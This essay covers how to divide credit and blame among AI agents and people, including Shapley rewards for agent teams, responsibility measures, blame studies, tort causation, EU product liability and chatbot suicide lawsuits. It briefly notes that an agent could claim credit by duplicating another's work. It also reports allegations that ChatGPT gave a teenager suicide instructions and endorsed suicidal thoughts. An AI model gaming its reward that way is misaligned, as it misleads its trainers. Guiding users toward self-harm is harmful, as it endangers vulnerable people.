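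Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose training language-model agents on Shapley credit instead. When a team succeeds, their method would replay the run with some of the agents replaced by a baseline, and use the results to calculate each agent's Shapley share. A judge would then label each of the agent's messages +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it fitted the agent's overall contribution:

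credit for a message = agent's share × (1/number of messages + λ × (label − average label))

Suppose an agent has a share of 0.6 and sends three messages with labels +1, 0 and −1. If λ is 0.25, the messages get 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, which add up to 0.6.

When a team fails completely, the total to divide is 0, so Yang and colleagues don't use Shapley shares for such runs. They would instead find the first message that put the run on course to fail and train the agent to prefer a corrected version of it. A later message that tries to repair the damage could still earn credit.

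This proposal is not evidence that Shapley rewards are effective, because Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and leave the experiments for future work. Their claim that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work holds for an agent that only copies, since it would have nothing to copy if the other agent were absent. But if either of two agents could do the whole task independently, each gets a Shapley share of 1/2, so an agent could take half of a colleague's credit by doing the same work again.

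*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tested a reward it describes as Shapley-based. One agent plans how to answer a question, and worker agents carry out parts of the plan using tools such as web search. The method averaged 32.56 across four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best rival, which used a shared reward. It also reduced the proportion of harmful calls to the worker agents from 5.48% to 4.40%.

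However, the reward doesn't average over groups or orders. A worker's credit is the result minus the result with their contribution masked. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as 0. These credits don't have to add up to the team's result, so the reward is effectively a difference reward. The training also kept a shared reward for correct answers and added one for using tools properly. The gains support giving agents individual feedback, but they don't show that the feedback should be a Shapley share.

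### Agents who know how blame will fall

People and AI agents may also change their behaviour because they know how responsibility will be assigned. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) studies agents who weigh their own reward against the responsibility they expect to bear. The paper's main example is two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. When braking, car 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 60% chance. The cars crash if neither stops.

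Suppose neither car brakes, so they are certain to crash. To divide responsibility, Mu and Najib ask how likely a crash would be if some of the cars behaved as they did and the rest tried to prevent it:

| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 100% |
| Car 1 only | 60% |
| Car 2 only | 20% |
| Neither | 12% |

The Shapley value gives car 1 a responsibility of 0.64 and car 2 a responsibility of 0.24. Car 1 gets more because it had the better chance of stopping. The total is 0.88, since the cars couldn't have avoided the other 12%.

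Mu and Najib then look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. They prove that a computer can find these equilibria for agents who care about both reward and responsibility, when each agent's goal is to reach or avoid certain situations. The memory needed grows moderately with the size of the problem, but the computation could still take a very long time.

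Agents that know the rule may still behave badly. Suppose we penalise each car by its Shapley responsibility, on a scale where a crash does 1 unit of harm in total and driving on without braking is worth 0.7 to each car. If neither car brakes, car 1 gains 0.7 and loses 0.64, while car 2 gains 0.7 and loses 0.24. Neither would do better by braking, so neither brakes. If car 1 had braked, though, the chance of a crash would have fallen by 80 percentage points. That would have prevented 0.8 units of expected harm, more than the 0.7 car 1 would have given up.

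Suppose instead we charge each car for the whole difference its choice makes to the chance of a crash. Car 1 would pay 0.8 for driving on, so it brakes. Car 2 then pays only 0.08 and keeps going. The cars' combined benefit, minus the expected cost of a crash, rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the highest they can achieve. The Shapley charge was too low to make car 1 brake because it split the effect between the two cars.

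A fee based on shares would weaken an adviser's incentives in the same way. Suppose the shop's survival is worth $100,000 and the AI company gets 1/12 of that if the shop survives. The company could spend $2,000 to have the AI check every supplier's records, which would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The check would be worth $10,000, but the company's expected fee would rise by only about $830, so the company wouldn't pay for it.

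The company would pay for it if its fee equalled the whole difference its advice made. But someone has to fund that fee. In the original shop example, the owner's willingness and the loan each made the whole difference to the shop's survival, so on the same terms the owner and the bank could each claim the full $100,000.

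## How do people and courts divide responsibility?

People judge responsibility without a formula, and psychologists have tested how closely their judgements match the formal rules. Courts have their own rules because they must use whatever evidence the parties can produce to decide who pays for an injury.

### Do people judge as the formulas do?

Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado (2010) had people play a counting game with three computer players. Each player counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, and the team's result depended on how far off the answers were. One version of the game added up everyone's errors, another used only the best answer, and another only the worst. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was for the result.

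The ratings changed with the version of the game, even though the players' task stayed the same. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted the ratings better than the other models Gerstenberg and Lagnado tried. So people seem to take backups into account, as that formula does, and they hold someone partly responsible even when that person wasn't decisive.

Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found that people's judgements of a team member depended on how many ways that member could have become decisive, and not only on the easiest one. The formula leaves this number out. In their three experiments, some team members were complements, who all had to succeed, and others were substitutes, so that one success was enough. People put more blame on a member who failed if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. This suggests that people would give extra credit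 to the AI that backed up two friends, although the formula gave all three advisers 1/2.

In a 2013 paper, the same three researchers proposed that people also consider how important someone seemed before anybody acted. On this view, the bank would get extra credit because everyone could see in advance that the shop needed a loan.

None of these models makes different people's responsibility scores add up to a fixed total, so the experiments support something like a degree of responsibility but don't show that people think in Shapley shares. The experiments also used games with known rules, where nobody had to guess what would have happened otherwise.

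### How much did the person add?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested ResQu, a measure designed for people who work with automated systems. ResQu uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has 0.

human responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

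Here H(X) is our uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the system recommended.

Suppose an AI tells the shopkeeper to accept half of the suppliers who approach her and reject the rest, and she follows each kind of recommendation 90% of the time. Before we know what the AI said, her choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Once we know, 0.47 bits remain, so her responsibility is 47%, even though she departs from the advice only 10% of the time. Her responsibility would be 0% if she always followed the AI and 100% if her choices had no connection with the advice.

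ResQu measures how well the advice predicts her choices, not how much it changes them, so the other 53% isn't the AI's share. If she and the AI read the same accounts and reach the same conclusions separately, her score is low even if she never looks at the advice. She would also score 0 if she always did the opposite of what the AI advised.

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students judged whether an item was faulty from the length of a rectangle, but the lengths of good and faulty items overlapped. Half the students had a large overlap, which made them less accurate, and half had a small one. Each student worked with two automated systems in turn, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. The researchers calculated the responsibility of someone who used each system as well as possible, then measured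 how the students behaved and asked how much they felt they had contributed.

| Student and system | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate student, less accurate system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate student, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate student, less accurate system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate student, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

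The prediction was far off only in the second row, where students trusted their own eyes too much and would have done better by copying the system every time. Their high measured responsibility was therefore a sign of worse decisions, and rewarding it would encourage them to override good advice.

The students' feelings broadly followed the measured figures. But Douer and Meyer found that the strongest link between the conditions and these feelings was how good the students thought the system was, ahead of how much they had actually contributed. If the same is true of advice, a company could get more credit from its users by making its AI seem more capable.

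ResQu also predicts that a person should take more responsibility when a system has different priorities from hers. For the less accurate students, predicted responsibility rises from 12% to 73% if the accurate system can still tell good items from faulty ones as well as before but flags 65% of the good ones as faulty. By the same logic, a shopkeeper should rely less on an AI that recommends loans too readily, even if it judges risk better than she does.

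### When the sensible choice is to obey

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies ResQu to a dairy in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once in 4,000 alerts, the sensor is wrong and the wash ruins a tank of milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can climb up and check the tank first, but the delay costs about 750 shekels if the tank is empty.

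The operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state correctly 90% of the time without the sensor. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the tank is 99.8% likely to be empty. Checking it would then cost about 748 shekels on average, while starting the wash would cost about 11. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's responsibility under ResQu is 0.

The researchers described an accident to five staff members. In the story, an operator obeyed a false alert, and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the tank involved half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four (a shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker) held the operator responsible.

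Douer and colleagues think the four were unfair to someone who had rightly trusted the system. Five people are too few to establish how common this reaction is, and the four weren't necessarily wrong. Starting the wash was a but-for cause of the loss, with a degree of responsibility of 1. ResQu describes what the operator adds over many alerts, while the staff were judging one accident. Some of them thought he should have called the supervisor. The zero is a good reason not to punish him, but it doesn't mean he had no part in what happened.

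Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a different measure for single events. It compares the person's final view with the views she would have formed from the system's information alone and from her own alone. Suppose the AI's report on a supplier would make the shopkeeper 90% confident, and her own enquiries would make her 60% confident. If she starts from even odds and the two sources are independent, together they should make her 93% confident. Because this is much closer to the AI's figure than to hers, her responsibility for the judgement is about 12% on this measure.

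They also score how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best action available. The score falls exponentially as the gap grows, so it depends on the units, and someone has to fix the scale before the score means anything. If her choice was worth $1,000 less than the best one, she scores 37% if we count in thousands of dollars and practically 0 if we count in single dollars.

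### Credit and blame when an AI advises

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked people in the United States about bail decisions, using cases from real records of Florida defendants whom a risk-assessment program had scored. In one study, 200 participants each read eight cases in which a judge followed advice to grant or deny bail. The advice came from an AI program in four cases and from another judge in the other four. Participants learned whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, then rated how much they agreed with statements about the adviser's responsibility.

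Participants gave AI and human advisers similar ratings for causing the outcome, for blame, and for a duty to compensate those harmed. On average, they were close to neutral about whether the adviser had caused the outcome, and they mostly disagreed that the adviser was to blame or owed compensation. But they distinguished between the advisers on statements about duties and abilities. For example, they agreed more strongly that a human adviser had the authority or the skills for the task.

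In a second study, the AI or the human made the decision instead of advising on it. Participants praised human decision-makers considerably more than AI ones but blamed them about equally. For advisers, Lima and colleagues found no such gap in praise. The participants were younger and more liberal than the American public, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people see AI advice as a weaker cause than the same advice from a person.

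Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame for the person who uses it. Credit usually depends on skill or effort, so someone who gets a good result from an AI with little of either deserves less credit. But carelessness is enough for blame, so the same person can be fully to blame for passing on something harmful without checking it.

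Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced helpful or harmful content with an ordinary language model, with one trained on that person's earlier work, or with no AI. They generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants assigned more blame to people who had used either model than to people who had used none.

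This asymmetry is a problem for any rule that treats blame as negative credit, as several of the formal measures do. If a shopkeeper copies an AI's plan and prospers, people may give her less credit than if she had devised it herself, but if she copies its tax advice and gets a fine, they may blame her no less. The credit she loses doesn't necessarily go to the AI, since people may think that nobody did anything admirable.

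### Causing harm and having to pay for it

Courts separate whether somebody caused an injury from whether they must pay for it. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness was a cause in fact of the harm. The harm must also be of a kind that the law holds careless people liable for, a requirement lawyers call proximate or legal cause. The court works out who pays how much only after these requirements are met. A bank that makes an ordinary loan to a shop may be a but-for cause of everything the shop does afterwards, but it owes nothing because it did nothing wrong.

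Courts usually test for cause in fact with the but-for test, but they know it fails when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In a 1920 case of this kind, Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to let a railway escape liability for its fire merely because another fire would have done the same damage. The court asked instead whether the railway's fire was a substantial factor in the loss.

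California uses the substantial-factor test for negligence in general. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces this to *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 California Supreme Court decision. A boy had drowned while another family was looking after him. The jury found the couple negligent but did not consider their negligence a "proximate" cause of his death. The Supreme Court objected to that word because it could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest to the death in time or place. The same mistake would benefit advisers, because someone else always acts after them.

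The substantial-factor and but-for tests usually agree. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. Under the instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, except where several causes were each sufficient. If an AI and a friend both carelessly recommended the same fraudulent supplier, and either recommendation would have been enough, each could therefore be liable even though neither passes the but-for test.

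Someone who sues over careless advice generally also has to show that she relied on it, which excludes the unopened letter. The owner's choice to follow the advice doesn't normally protect the adviser, because that is the most foreseeable response to advice. But a court may decide that a reckless or bizarre response was outside the risk that made the advice careless.

### More likely than not

In civil cases, the claimant usually has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more than 50% likely. Douer and Meyer explain that courts then treat the more probable version of events as certain and traditionally award full damages or nothing.

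Suppose an AI's careless advice raises the proportion of shops that close from 20% to 30%. If it never saves a shop, the advice causes 10 of every 30 closures. Each owner can show only a one-in-three chance that the advice caused hers, so all 30 lose in court and the AI company pays nothing for the ten shops it ruined. If the advice instead raises closures to 45%, each owner's probability is 25/45, or 56%. All 45 owners win, including the 20 whose shops would have closed anyway.

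The threshold is a doubling of the risk, from 20% to 40% in this example. In 1995, a US appeals court required families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, to provide evidence that it had more than doubled the risk, unless they had some other way to distinguish their cases.

This reasoning can be unfair to claimants. One in three is only the lower limit of the probability of necessity, so a risk that less than doubles doesn't prove that the advice probably made no difference.

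Some courts have relaxed the all-or-nothing rule for lost chances. In 1983, Washington's Supreme Court considered the case of a patient whose late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but the court let the claim proceed. One way to compensate such a loss is to pay for the lost chance itself, here 14% of the value of survival. This would suit advice well, because most advice only changes the odds, and it removes the sudden jump from no compensation to full compensation at 50%. If the owners in the example with 30 closures had equal losses, paying each of them a third of her loss would cost the AI company the same as paying ten of them in full.

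### Dividing the bill

Suppose the shopkeeper loses $100,000, and a court assigns 30% of the fault to an AI company, 50% to a supplier and 20% to her for not reading the contract. Under comparative fault, her award falls by her 20% share, to $80,000.

How much the AI company pays depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. With several liability, each defendant pays only its own part, so the company pays $30,000. With joint and several liability, the shopkeeper can collect the whole $80,000 from either defendant, and whoever pays can then try to recover the other's part. If the supplier is bankrupt, the AI company bears the full $80,000. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to non-economic losses such as pain and suffering.

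Under joint and several liability, one party can end up paying for the whole loss, much like the charges that made each self-driving car pay for its whole effect. But the injured person can't collect twice, so the total never exceeds the loss. If one defendant can't pay, the rule protects her by making a defendant who can pay cover the shortfall.

The percentages of fault are shares in the strict sense, since they add up to 100%. Juries and judges set them by weighing how careless each party was and how closely its conduct was connected with the harm, without using a formula. A figure of 30% therefore doesn't measure how much of the loss the advice caused.

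Sometimes nobody can tell which defendant caused the harm. In 1980, California's Supreme Court considered claims by women who had developed cancer or other conditions after their mothers took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and after so many years the women often couldn't identify which one had supplied their mothers. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it hadn't made the DES that the woman's mother took.

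Market-share liability can make each company pay roughly for the harm it caused overall, even if it divides responsibility wrongly in every individual case. It is less suitable for AI advice because a saved conversation normally shows which assistant gave the advice, and different assistants aren't interchangeable the way pills with the same formula are.

### Can a court use the Shapley value?

The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey argue that the Shapley value can help courts divide responsibility. In *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013) and *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they study harms that happen in sequence, where each wrongdoer after the first adds damage that would not have occurred without the earlier wrongdoers.

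We can apply their approach to the shop. Suppose an AI carelessly recommends a bad supplier, which costs the owner $30,000. Her accountant then botches the attempt to recover the money, which costs another $20,000. Without the AI's mistake, there would have been nothing to recover, so the accountant alone would have caused no damage. There are two orders to average:

| Order | Added by the AI | Added by the accountant |
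| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, then accountant | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Accountant, then AI | $50,000 | $0 |
| Average | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The accountant pays nothing towards the first loss and splits the second equally with the AI company. If the accountant was three times as careless as the AI company, we can use a weighted Shapley value, which assigns the accountant three quarters of the second loss. The AI company then pays $35,000 in total and the accountant $15,000.

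Dehez and Ferey point out that this matches a two-step procedure in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential American summary of injury law. The court first uses causation to separate the damage that each party could have contributed to. It then divides any damage that several parties caused together according to their responsibility. The weighted Shapley value combines these two steps into one calculation.

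This is a better argument for Shapley shares than the ones we considered for credit. There is a fixed bill to divide, so it makes sense to require that the shares add up to the total (efficiency). The law also determines who the players are. Only parties at fault can owe anything, so it doesn't matter how many other conditions the shop needed.

But the formula doesn't set the weights, which come from the court's view of how badly each party behaved. In the example, all the disagreement over the second loss would be about those weights. The court also has to know what the damage would have been without each wrongdoer, a counterfactual that every other rule needs too. And the matching legal procedure covers only compensation for harm, so it doesn't settle whether credit for a success should be divided in the same way.

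### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes some of these facts easier to prove. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

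The directive requires courts to presume that a defect caused the damage in two situations. The first is when the claimant has shown a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. The second is when the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is at least likely. Courts can presume a defect on similar grounds, or because the company failed to disclose relevant evidence. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

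Suppose an AI health assistant misreads units and tells a user to take ten times the right dose, and she is poisoned. If she proves the software was faulty, the court will probably presume that the fault caused the poisoning. The company then has to disprove this, for instance by showing that she never followed the advice. This puts the risk of missing records on the company, which is usually better able to keep them.

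If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. A company doesn't owe the victim any less when somebody else's act also contributed, so the AI's maker would owe no less if a friend had given the victim the same bad advice. A company may owe less, or nothing, if the victim's own fault contributed.

Our shopkeeper would get little from the directive. It covers individuals' claims for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data, but not for the failure of a business. It may also be hard to apply to advice. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product, so courts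 will have to decide when a chatbot's harmful answer is a software defect rather than just bad information.

### What the chatbot lawsuits say about causation

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that they accuse the company of distributing a defective product that gave a minor detailed suicide instructions, and of failing to warn parents of known dangers.

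OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, says that "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", Adam's misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". Thubron reports that the company also pointed to other possible causes, saying Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, that people he had turned to for help had ignored him, and that he had taken more of a medication that made his depression worse. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, and that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

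The two sides are partly arguing about different legal questions. Evidence that Adam was already at risk bears on whether he would have died without ChatGPT. The claim that he misused ChatGPT could matter even if the court finds that ChatGPT was a cause, because it might reduce what OpenAI owes.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits by December. A related federal case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is going ahead separately. The judge found that the state proceedings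 would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family tries to rule out other explanations. They say he had no history of mental illness, and that police investigators named his long exposure to personalised philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody.

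The family is making two causal claims, one about the philosophical discussions and one about the missing warning. The first compares what happened with a world in which Mathias never had the discussions, and the second with a world in which ChatGPT told his parents. A court could accept either claim and reject the other.

Focal News reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families could lose the benefit of strict product liability, which doesn't require them to prove carelessness. They would still have their negligence claims, but under either theory they must prove that ChatGPT was a cause of the harm.
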